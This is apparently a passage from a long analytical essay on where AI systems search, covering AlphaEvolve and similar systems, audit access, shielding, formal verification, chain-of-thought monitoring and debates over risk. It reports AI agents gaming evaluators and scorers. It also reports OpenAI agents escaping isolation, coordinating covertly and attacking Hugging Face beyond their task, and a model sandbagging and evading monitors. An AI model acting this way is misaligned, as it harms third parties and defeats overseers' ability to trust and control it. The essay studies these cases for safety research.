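Developers also choose which of their results to publish. Astra's 99.9% is the best of six adapter scores, but the lowest was 96.7%, so the choice made little difference. Imbue tested its own system, and OpenAI ran its own tests on Sol. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in Astra's launch post after publishing it. ARC Prize tested Astra and Land's system itself on private tasks, so those results are more dependable.

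### How AlphaEvolve searches

Land's system needed judges because it couldn't check an answer to an ARC puzzle. Where a program can score every candidate, a scaffold can run a much longer search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's system for such problems. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator, a function h that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers to maximise. AlphaEvolve then repeats this loop:

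1. The code draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the instructions.
3. A language model proposes a change, usually by quoting some lines and writing their replacement.
4. The code applies the change to produce a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. The user can put easy tests first, so that weak programs fail early and waste little computation.
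6. The code stores promising children in the database, where they can become parents.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about networks to explain why it can help to search for a program that builds a solution instead of searching for the solution directly. The puzzle is to join 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four links. A simple search would add or remove one link at a time and keep the changes that raise the score, which is the number of links minus a penalty for forbidden loops. AlphaEvolve can instead change a program that draws the network. The best solution is a highly regular network with 175 links, which a short program can describe but a link-by-link search can easily miss.

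AlphaEvolve's selection rule is less compact than AlphaZero's. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that an evolutionary algorithm in the database selects which programs go into future prompts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct, top-ranked programs return to the database.

Ranking by score alone would soon fill the database with near copies of one program, so the system borrows from two older methods. An island model keeps several populations that develop mostly apart. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a similar pipeline, in which the database ranks programs by score or diversity and deletes some when it is full.

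The language model thus generates the candidates and code selects which ones to keep, although users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, and add the grade to the scores. DeepMind's commercial version divides the work in the same way. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the models, the database and the prompt builder as parts of the service, but the evaluator depends on the customer's problem.

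### A search for better searches

Running a large language model is slow compared with checking a small network of points. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly used what they call search mode, in which each program in the database is itself a search algorithm. The evaluator gives the program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and scores it by the best object it finds. One call to the language model can lead to millions of fast trials.

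Search mode has two layers of external search. People wrote the outer loop, which compares search programs, and the language model wrote those inner programs, which compare mathematical objects. Georgiev and colleagues say the inner programs are hard to interpret, but anyone can check the objects they produce.

AlphaEvolve's results are among the best evidence that systems combining neural networks with explicit search can make new discoveries. Novikov and colleagues report that it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. These are DeepMind's own figures, but mathematicians can verify each construction independently.

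Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, helps separate the model's contribution from the loop's. FunSearch needed millions of samples from small language models and did no better with larger ones, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands and improves as its models improve. A better model can therefore replace much of the trial and error, though AlphaEvolve's richer prompts and longer evaluations may also explain some of the difference.

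Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one whose output cost about a thirtieth as much. On a fairly simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still cheaper overall, and the whole search cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that used only strong models did worse than runs that occasionally included cheaper, weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

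The user also contributes to the optimisation. On one problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only fairly poor constructions. When Georgiev and colleagues told it how good a construction was possible, but not how to build one, it soon found much better constructions and eventually reached that level.

### Loopholes in the evaluator

A long search also finds the evaluator's mistakes. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only 1,000 points, the search may settle on a function that drops below zero between them. The evaluator can have such a gap even though its code is short and readable.

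*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an evolutionary system called Vesper, in which a separate agent reviews each candidate program and rejects those that exploit the evaluator. Vesper also replaces the single model call that proposes a change with a coding agent that works on the program by itself. Models therefore make more of the choices that code would otherwise make, including part of the decision about which candidates to keep.

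A formal proof, where one is available, closes the gap more firmly. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions and DeepMind's Deep Think wrote a proof that it works. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks each step. AlphaProof's evaluator is that checker, so a persuasive but invalid argument gets no credit. The proof for the four-dimensional case was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalise, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

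### Agents that organised themselves

Engineers designed AlphaEvolve so that attempts would share their results. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents set up such sharing themselves. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages on a shared internal system. Many of those agents later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

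METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

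The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into through the intended weakness, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these targets. Within hours they could produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

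As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents spent days trying to satisfy an evaluator that existed only in their reasoning. A reader can find AlphaEvolve's objective in the function h, but could not have found these agents' objective in the code that scored their tasks.

The message board had some of the functions of AlphaEvolve's database, since agents posted partial results that others built on. But no program ranked the entries or decided who would read them. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], took on much of the organising. It considered several ways of fooling the scorer and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

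The agents also developed conventions, such as posting HOLD or STOP to keep others from interfering. These sometimes failed, and conflicts broke out. When the attack on Hugging Face began to look promising, hundreds of agents left other projects to join it. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part.

The group compared approaches by how well they might serve a stated goal, so it arguably meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. Yet no engineer had designed this search, and no single agent carried it out. The group's goal also differed from the one each agent had received. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought the research would be useful to many of them, and because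 they tended to help their peers. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain the tendency, but METR did not investigate it.

METR can't say how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. It believes that the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, partly because the experiments behind them required agents to sacrifice their own runs. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. Measuring the effect of coordination would require running the same tasks with and without a shared board.

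METR's evidence also has gaps. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read and summarise most of the material. It warns that these summaries may exaggerate the coordination and describe the agents' motives too charitably. OpenAI supplied the data, chose the dates and could remove confidential details, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, apart from omissions it marks. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because METR could trace most sampled messages back to the agents that wrote them. Its account of motive depends more on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

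## What can be verified at each location

METR's investigators could count the agents' messages because OpenAI gave them the logs. Auditors often get only a system's answers, which don't show whether or where the system searches.

Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 chess positions to three systems and gets the same moves from all of them. The first looks up moves in a table, the second is a network that compares continuations within its layers, and the third is a network with a tree search around it. The first system's table might contain only those positions, and the system might play a random legal move in any other. The other two might keep playing well but lose to different tricks. The auditor can't tell from the results how any of the three will play in a new position.

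Tests can support a statistical conclusion. A system that went wrong in one position out of 3,300 would pass 10,000 randomly drawn tests only about 5% of the time, so if a system passes them all, the auditor can be fairly confident that its error rate is lower than that. This conclusion covers only positions drawn in the same way. Rings like those that defeated KataGo are rare in ordinary games, so a random sample would probably have missed them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about such a system without further assumptions.

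### Access that separates the three systems

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers the weights, the activations and the freedom to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access means information about how developers built and deployed the system, including its source code. This table shows what different kinds of evidence would reveal about the three chess systems:

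| Evidence | Lookup table | Network that searches in its layers | Network with external search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-budget setting | None | None, unless the layers can run repeatedly | Changing it changes the choice of moves |
| Running time | Short and constant | Constant if the number of layers is fixed | Grows with the budget |
| Logs | One lookup per move | One network call per move | Many calls per move, with visit counts |
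| Activations | None | May represent alternative continuations | Reveal each call's computation but not the tree |

Running time is the easiest of these to observe, but a company can disguise it by adding a delay or storing earlier answers. An auditor also can't use it to tell a network that searches in its layers from one of the same size that recognises good moves. To distinguish them, the auditor needs to see the activations and run the kind of experiments that researchers ran on Leela and the Sokoban agents.

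Source code belongs to outside-the-box access, which matters for hybrid systems because an auditor who had all of AlphaZero's weights, but not the program around them, would not find the tree search. Casper and colleagues recount that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. That may be true of performance, but if a program uses best-of-n sampling, an auditor can read n in its code and could at best estimate it from the system's answers.

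If an auditor can adjust the computation budget and finds that the system improves with more computation, that suggests the system searches, but other procedures also improve. Long division gets another digit right at each step without comparing answers. If a network answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine answers will be right 73% of the time, although nothing has scored them against an objective. A system that searches may also fail to improve, because it has already found the best move or because its evaluator scores moves wrongly.

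*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a later paper on audit access, defends black-box testing as the minimum that every audit should include. It points out that such tests work for any kind of system, carry fewer risks than stronger access, and show how the system would behave in practice. This last advantage depends on testing the system as people will use it, since a model's score can depend heavily on its harness, as Astra's did. It also depends on the system behaving the same way during an audit as it does in ordinary use.

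### Proofs about the search program

Auditors who can read the search code can prove some things about it without knowing the network's weights. AlphaZero's program adds only legal moves to its tree and plays one of the moves at the top, so it can't play an illegal move whatever the network outputs. Auditors can also prove a limit on computation. Each simulation adds at most one position, so a branch can't be more than k moves long after k simulations. With 800 simulations, the program therefore runs the network at most 800 times and makes at most 1 + 2 + … + 800, or 320,400, selection steps. Both proofs assume that the code implements the rules of chess correctly and that the network always returns usable numbers.

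Some researchers have argued from the theory of computation that nobody could prove a superintelligent system safe, because it could run any program and no procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* argues that this doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. A program that prints one sentence and stops is predictable, and engineers can choose to write programs they can reason about. They don't have this choice when a scaffold runs code written by a model, as Astra's PRO-LONG harness did. The scaffold could refuse to run any program without a proof of safety, but it would then refuse many harmless ones.

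### Shielding

A scaffold can block forbidden actions, but checking only the next step may not be enough. Suppose a robot moves along a row of squares with lava on square 10. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it, or lower it by one, and its new speed is the number of squares it then moves. The robot is on square 5 at speed 2. If it speeds up to 3, it lands safely on square 8. But even if it slows to 2 on the next step, it lands on the lava.

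A shield is a program that rules out such actions in advance. It starts with all the states (here, combinations of square and speed) that are not already failures. It then removes any state from which every available action might lead out of the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. From any remaining state, the robot can stay safe indefinitely. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state this way, as one from which the controller has a strategy that keeps it safe whatever the environment does. In the example, the shield would let the robot keep its speed or brake, but not accelerate.

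*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the learning agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. In both cases the safety guarantee holds for any agent, including an untrained one, because the shield never uses the agent's weights.

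The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. Suppose the floor is icy, and the robot may slide one square further than intended each time it moves. If it keeps its speed of 2, it may end up on square 8, and then on square 10 even if it brakes. A shield that accounted for the ice would allow only braking from the start, but one that didn't would still let the robot keep its speed.

Software can sometimes produce the model automatically. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in small grid worlds, including a slippery one with lava. A single command translates the environment into a formal model, and another program computes the shield once, before training. This is possible because the environment is itself a program; no similar command exists for a hospital or a company's computer network.

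Shields can also allow a small risk, for example by accepting any action after which the robot can still keep its chance of reaching the lava below 1%. These risks can add up, so an agent that took an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of failing at least once.

Neither a shield nor a proof about the search loop verifies a learned evaluator. AlphaZero's moves would be just as legal if its value network had random weights, and KataGo's losing moves against the adversary were legal too. The proofs apply to all possible weights, so they hold whether or not training produced good ones. A shield can exclude bad actions described in its model, but the evaluator still guides the choice among the rest.

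### Checking an answer instead of a search

A proof checker avoids this problem because it has no learned part and accepts only steps that follow by fixed rules. The guarantee is the same whether the proof comes from a tree search like AlphaProof's, a single forward pass or a person. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that a checker can be a few hundred lines of code. Anyone who trusts those lines doesn't need to understand how the proof was found, or even the proof itself.

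ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on such tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases.

The checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one people wanted. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and a search for the shortest provable program could easily find it. The engineer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This gap in the specification resembles the loopholes that AlphaEvolve found in its evaluators, except that here every step of the proof is valid.

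In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to put more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Someone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the version of the system they are using.

A valid proof also doesn't show what an agent did while looking for it. Even a perfect checker for the OpenAI agents' final answers would not have detected their attack on Hugging Face.

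### What reasoning text reveals

A language model that searches in generated text leaves a record, usually called its chain of thought. A person or another language model can monitor this record for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper with contributors from several competing AI companies, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

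Written reasoning can show how a model reached its answer because some tasks require more steps than the model can carry out in one forward pass. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that on sufficiently difficult tasks, the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation. On an easy task, a model could work out its answer within its layers and write almost anything before giving it. Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models reached them.

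The 2025 paper proposes measuring the text's legibility, which is whether a reader can follow it, and its coverage, which is whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Another language model can easily score both. But a clear and complete argument might not be the one that produced the answer. A stronger test would be to alter the text and see whether the answer changes. In the chess model that writes out its search tree, for example, an experimenter could raise the score of a losing branch and see whether the model then chooses it.

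Developers can also lose this source of evidence by changing how they train or build models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses "monitorability" to mean how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decline "substantial".

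OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and sometimes it could do the same in sabotage tasks. This also weakens the case for black-box testing, because a model that can hide its ability from a monitor can give auditors misleading answers.

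OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and it suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This would fit the idea that difficult tasks force a model to write its reasoning down. OpenAI also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought.

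This makes OpenAI's other safety evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but the flags would also halve with no change in behaviour if a monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's. Monitors that can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning are less vulnerable to this problem, because the logs show a file deletion whatever the model wrote about it.

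Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times and so allow more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models did all their reasoning without writing it out, though they said it did not necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor. If models did reason that way, a search that now has to appear in text could take place in the activations.

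### Proving properties of a network

Verifying a neural network means proving that it behaves acceptably for every input in some set, or finding an input for which it doesn't. For an image classifier, the set might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount in each pixel, and acceptable behaviour might mean giving them all the same label as the photograph.

Most of the leading verification tools calculate bounds on a network's output. For example, a network might have two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and output their sum. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can be as large as 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove this. If the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, one of the units is always zero on each side, so the upper bound is 1 in both halves,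 which proves the property.

Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. If 50 units could each be on or off, there may be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Verifiers use tighter bounds to rule out most cases without examining them. The verifier is therefore a search program too, and one tool draws on work that uses Monte Carlo tree search.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes an annual competition with 3,618 problems, each with a time limit. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The two networks in the benchmark devoted to vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because its proposers made them shallow and narrow enough to verify. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Schultz and colleagues' board-game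 transformer has 2.7 billion parameters, over 35,000 times as many as either of them. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers accept a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A language model wrote most of the second-place tool over two months. The tool evidently works well, but people have less reason to trust a large verifier than a short proof checker.

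Even if a network is small enough to verify, the property has to be a precise condition on its inputs and outputs. "The value network prefers positions that are really winning" doesn't qualify unless somebody can define which positions are winning. For KataGo, a verifier would need a formal description that covers every doomed ring, and with that description, programmers could build the test directly into the search code. A proof about inputs and outputs also wouldn't show whether a network searches, since a lookup table could satisfy the same condition.

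Interpretability can provide evidence on this question, but not proof. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence that it doesn't than any number of sample conversations. But a failed classifier may only mean that researchers tried the wrong kind. Researchers have traced the Sokoban agent's planning in its weights, but even this does not prove how the agent behaves on every level.

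### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to obtain guarantees without understanding the network. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

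A developer can apply a verifier to the whole system or to each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee would hold even if the AI were uninterpretable, so the location of its search would not matter. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing falls in the lower levels, and they consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough.

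Moving search into code makes the whole system verifiable only if the code can also check the result without a learned evaluator. AlphaZero's search is in readable code, and the rules of chess are a perfect world model. The specification could be that it never throws away a winning position, but nobody can prove this because the search relies mostly on the value network. In noughts and crosses, a program can check this by examining every continuation.

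Outside games, the world model is the main point of dispute. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson says about half of all Mars missions have failed and attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

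Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He also considers even small language models far too large to verify, and says that proofs will be irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. This last point seems too strong. Ladner and colleagues found that rounding can change the verdict on cases very close to a boundary, which is a reason to leave a margin rather than discard every proof.

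*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be reliable even if it can't predict the exact temperature. The post also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when they differ. In one such design, which is close to shielding, the verifier only has to prove that the simpler controller could still recover over the next few steps.

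These measures would help, but the post's example of modelling a physical process has no guarantee of accuracy. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had proved how large its errors could be. Small errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof based on it holds in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

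The critics' argument is weaker when they judge the proposal by its hardest applications. Dickson objects that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating human bodies for years. A commenter on his post replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something narrower, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. A synthesiser that refuses a fixed list of sequences is such a system, though it would not protect against a pathogen missing from the list.

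ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work behind such checks and to build agreement that it should be deployed only that way. Ammann writes that timely international agreement has become less likely. ARIA has also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, because general models were improving faster than it had expected. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple has suggested a formally verified firewall. A firewall is software, so engineers can describe much of its behaviour exactly, and a checker can verify the finished code without access to the model that wrote it.

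### The locations compared

| Location | What people can inspect | What they can prove | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| External search code | Source code, budget, candidates and logs | Legal outputs, limits on computation, and avoidance of forbidden states in a given model | Why a learned evaluator prefers one candidate |
| Exact evaluator, such as a proof checker | The checker, the formal statement and the proof | That the answer satisfies the formal statement | Whether the statement captures what people want, and what the system did to find the answer |
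| Generated text | The written steps, if the developer shares them | The correctness of any step written in a formal language | Whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer |
| Forward pass | Weights and activations, with white-box access | Narrow properties over defined sets of inputs, mostly for small networks | Most of the algorithm in a large network, including whether it searches and for what |

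## Arguments about which location carries the risk

People who agree about what auditors can verify still disagree about where the danger lies, because part of the system stays opaque wherever the search happens. Some trust external search because people can read its plans, while others distrust it because it finds plans that the evaluator overrates. Others worry more about search that a network has learned. Training can also move search from one place to another.

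### Plans that people can read

The most optimistic account of external search comes from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent, as they use the term, calls a language model repeatedly and stores its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and others (2023) built for a simulated town called Smallville:

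1. The program records each agent's observations as sentences in a "memory stream".
2. The language model scores these memories for importance and relevance.
3. The model also draws general conclusions from them, which join the other memories.
4. Each day the model writes a plan based on the important memories, and revises it as things happen.

One agent, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the other residents for votes. Anyone who opened the agent's files could have read both the goal and the plan.

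Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid two common failures of training. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent needs no such reward, because people can tell it to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. People can also tell it which things are only means to an end. And because its plans are in plain language, a person or a weaker AI system can stop a dangerous one.

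To show how much this might matter, they start from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for many kinds of goal. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
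| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the sizes of the reductions to illustrate their argument and did not measure them. The reductions also depend heavily on the assumption that the stored sentences show what the agent is really doing. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and the risk in that case is still 10%, the overall risk is about 1%, or roughly 20 times the figure in the third column.

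The best objection is that the readable steps may depend on judgements that people can't read. In Smallville, the language model decided which memories mattered and what to do about them, and people can't tell why from its weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this, but point out that people's plans also depend on neurons that nobody can interpret. They consider a future model with its own goals that plans a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves those goals. They think this is unlikely because the model isn't told that its answers control an agent, and because it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

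These assumptions fit the agents of 2023 better than those of 2026. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned at length about how a scorer might judge their transcripts, so they evidently had some idea of their situation. The group's goal also differed from the task each agent had received, which shows that stating a goal in words doesn't settle what an agent will pursue. METR could reconstruct much of the attack because the agents had written so much down, but this readable text had not prevented it. GPT-6 Astra's better harness on ARC-AGI-3 kept the model's reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize couldn't read.

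Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest checks such as having GPT-4 grade each plan for danger, or acting only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of recommending a particular dangerous plan, all ten would do so once in ten billion cases. If they all had the same blind spot, they could all recommend it in 10% of cases. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots. In one of Land's ARC puzzles, even models from three companies made the same wrong assumption.

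The philosopher Yum raises a different objection, that an agent that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini replies that the original paper was about people losing control of AI, not about deliberate misuse. That is a fair answer, but it means the percentages in the table don't include the risk of misuse.

### Search that finds the evaluator's mistakes

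Some alignment researchers think explicit search over plans is dangerous in itself. They imagine a planner that searches only for the plan an evaluator scores highest. Any learned evaluator overrates some plans, and the experiments with best-of-n sampling showed that the more plans the search considers, the more likely it is to choose an overrated one. If the plans can be long and varied enough, one of them will probably get a top score through deception, for instance by manipulating the people whose judgement the evaluator predicts. The planner would then choose that plan over any honest one.

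Improving the evaluator along with the planner may not stop the planner from exploiting it. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but this advantage can disappear when the planner uses information about how the evaluator works to produce plans that exploit it. Similarly, new adversaries still beat the Go program KataGo after nine rounds of defensive training.

These researchers distinguish between using an evaluation to make a choice and aiming for a high evaluation. A person choosing between three holidays might guess how much she would enjoy each. If she realised that an advertisement had inflated one guess, she would lower it, because she wants to enjoy the holiday, not just expect to. A best-of-n program returns the highest-scoring answer, with no step to correct an inflated score.

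In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) accepts part of this argument. He proposes AlphaGo Zero's training method as a model for building aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what people want. But he says that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned.

One reply is that real searches are limited. As the earlier best-of-16 calculation showed, a small search will rarely return a deceptive plan that the model writes only once in a million attempts. A search that draws a million plans has a 63% chance of finding one. But keeping the search small helps only if the model proposing the plans is safe. A model trained to get high scores from the same evaluator may propose deceptive plans much more often. A search like AlphaEvolve's can also approach a loophole gradually, because it builds on its earlier attempts.

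The argument also doesn't apply when the evaluator is exact. The rules of Go score every finished game correctly, so even an arbitrarily strong search can't find one that is overrated. However, no exact evaluator exists for most of what people might ask an agent to do, such as running a company.

A third reply is that the alternative has a similar weakness. The critics would prefer an AI that wants the outcome itself, but training would have to produce this desire and could easily produce a slightly different one. An agent trained to keep patients healthy might come to want good test results, and would then look for plans that produce good results in sick patients. Defenders of the alternative argue that slightly wrong values do less damage because the agent isn't searching for their flaws. Their opponents think an agent that pursues such values hard enough would also end up far from what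 people wanted. Both sides are arguing from theory, and the answer probably depends on how large the errors are in each case.

### Objectives that nobody chose

If the search is in code, people at least know that it exists and which evaluator it uses. A learned search may have an objective that nobody specified and that goes unnoticed. The argument that learned search is the greater danger has three premises: training sometimes produces networks that search, the training data don't fully determine what they search for, and ordinary tests are unlikely to show whether they search for what was intended. Wrapping a search program around the network doesn't reliably prevent it from learning to search, since doing so may still improve its performance.

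The second premise has good experimental support. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that Langosco and others (2022) trained to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. When placed in levels with many keys and few chests, the agent still pursued keys as a goal in themselves. Another agent, trained to find cheese in a maze, had learned to head for the corner where the cheese was during training. In an experiment by Shah and others (2022), an agent that had learned to collect shields against monsters kept collecting them when there were no monsters.

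The rewards in these experiments were correct, but the agents learned the wrong goal. A network that had only learned a habit of picking up keys would soon fail if an unfamiliar obstacle blocked its way to them. One that could search for ways to get keys might find a way past the obstacle, which is why people worry about a wrong objective combined with a capable search. An operator can also switch off an external search or limit its budget, but a search within the weights has no such setting.

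However, none of these experiments shows that the agents searched, and they could have acted from habit. No study has isolated an unspecified objective of this kind in a deployed model. The Sokoban agent comes closest, but it is a small research network, and the same numbers represent both its plans and their scores.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely researchers were to find such an objective if one existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one. If the available methods would detect it 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they would detect it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. For large language models, the detection rate is probably closer to 10% than to 90%, since even the most ambitious studies explain the model's behaviour only on particular prompts.

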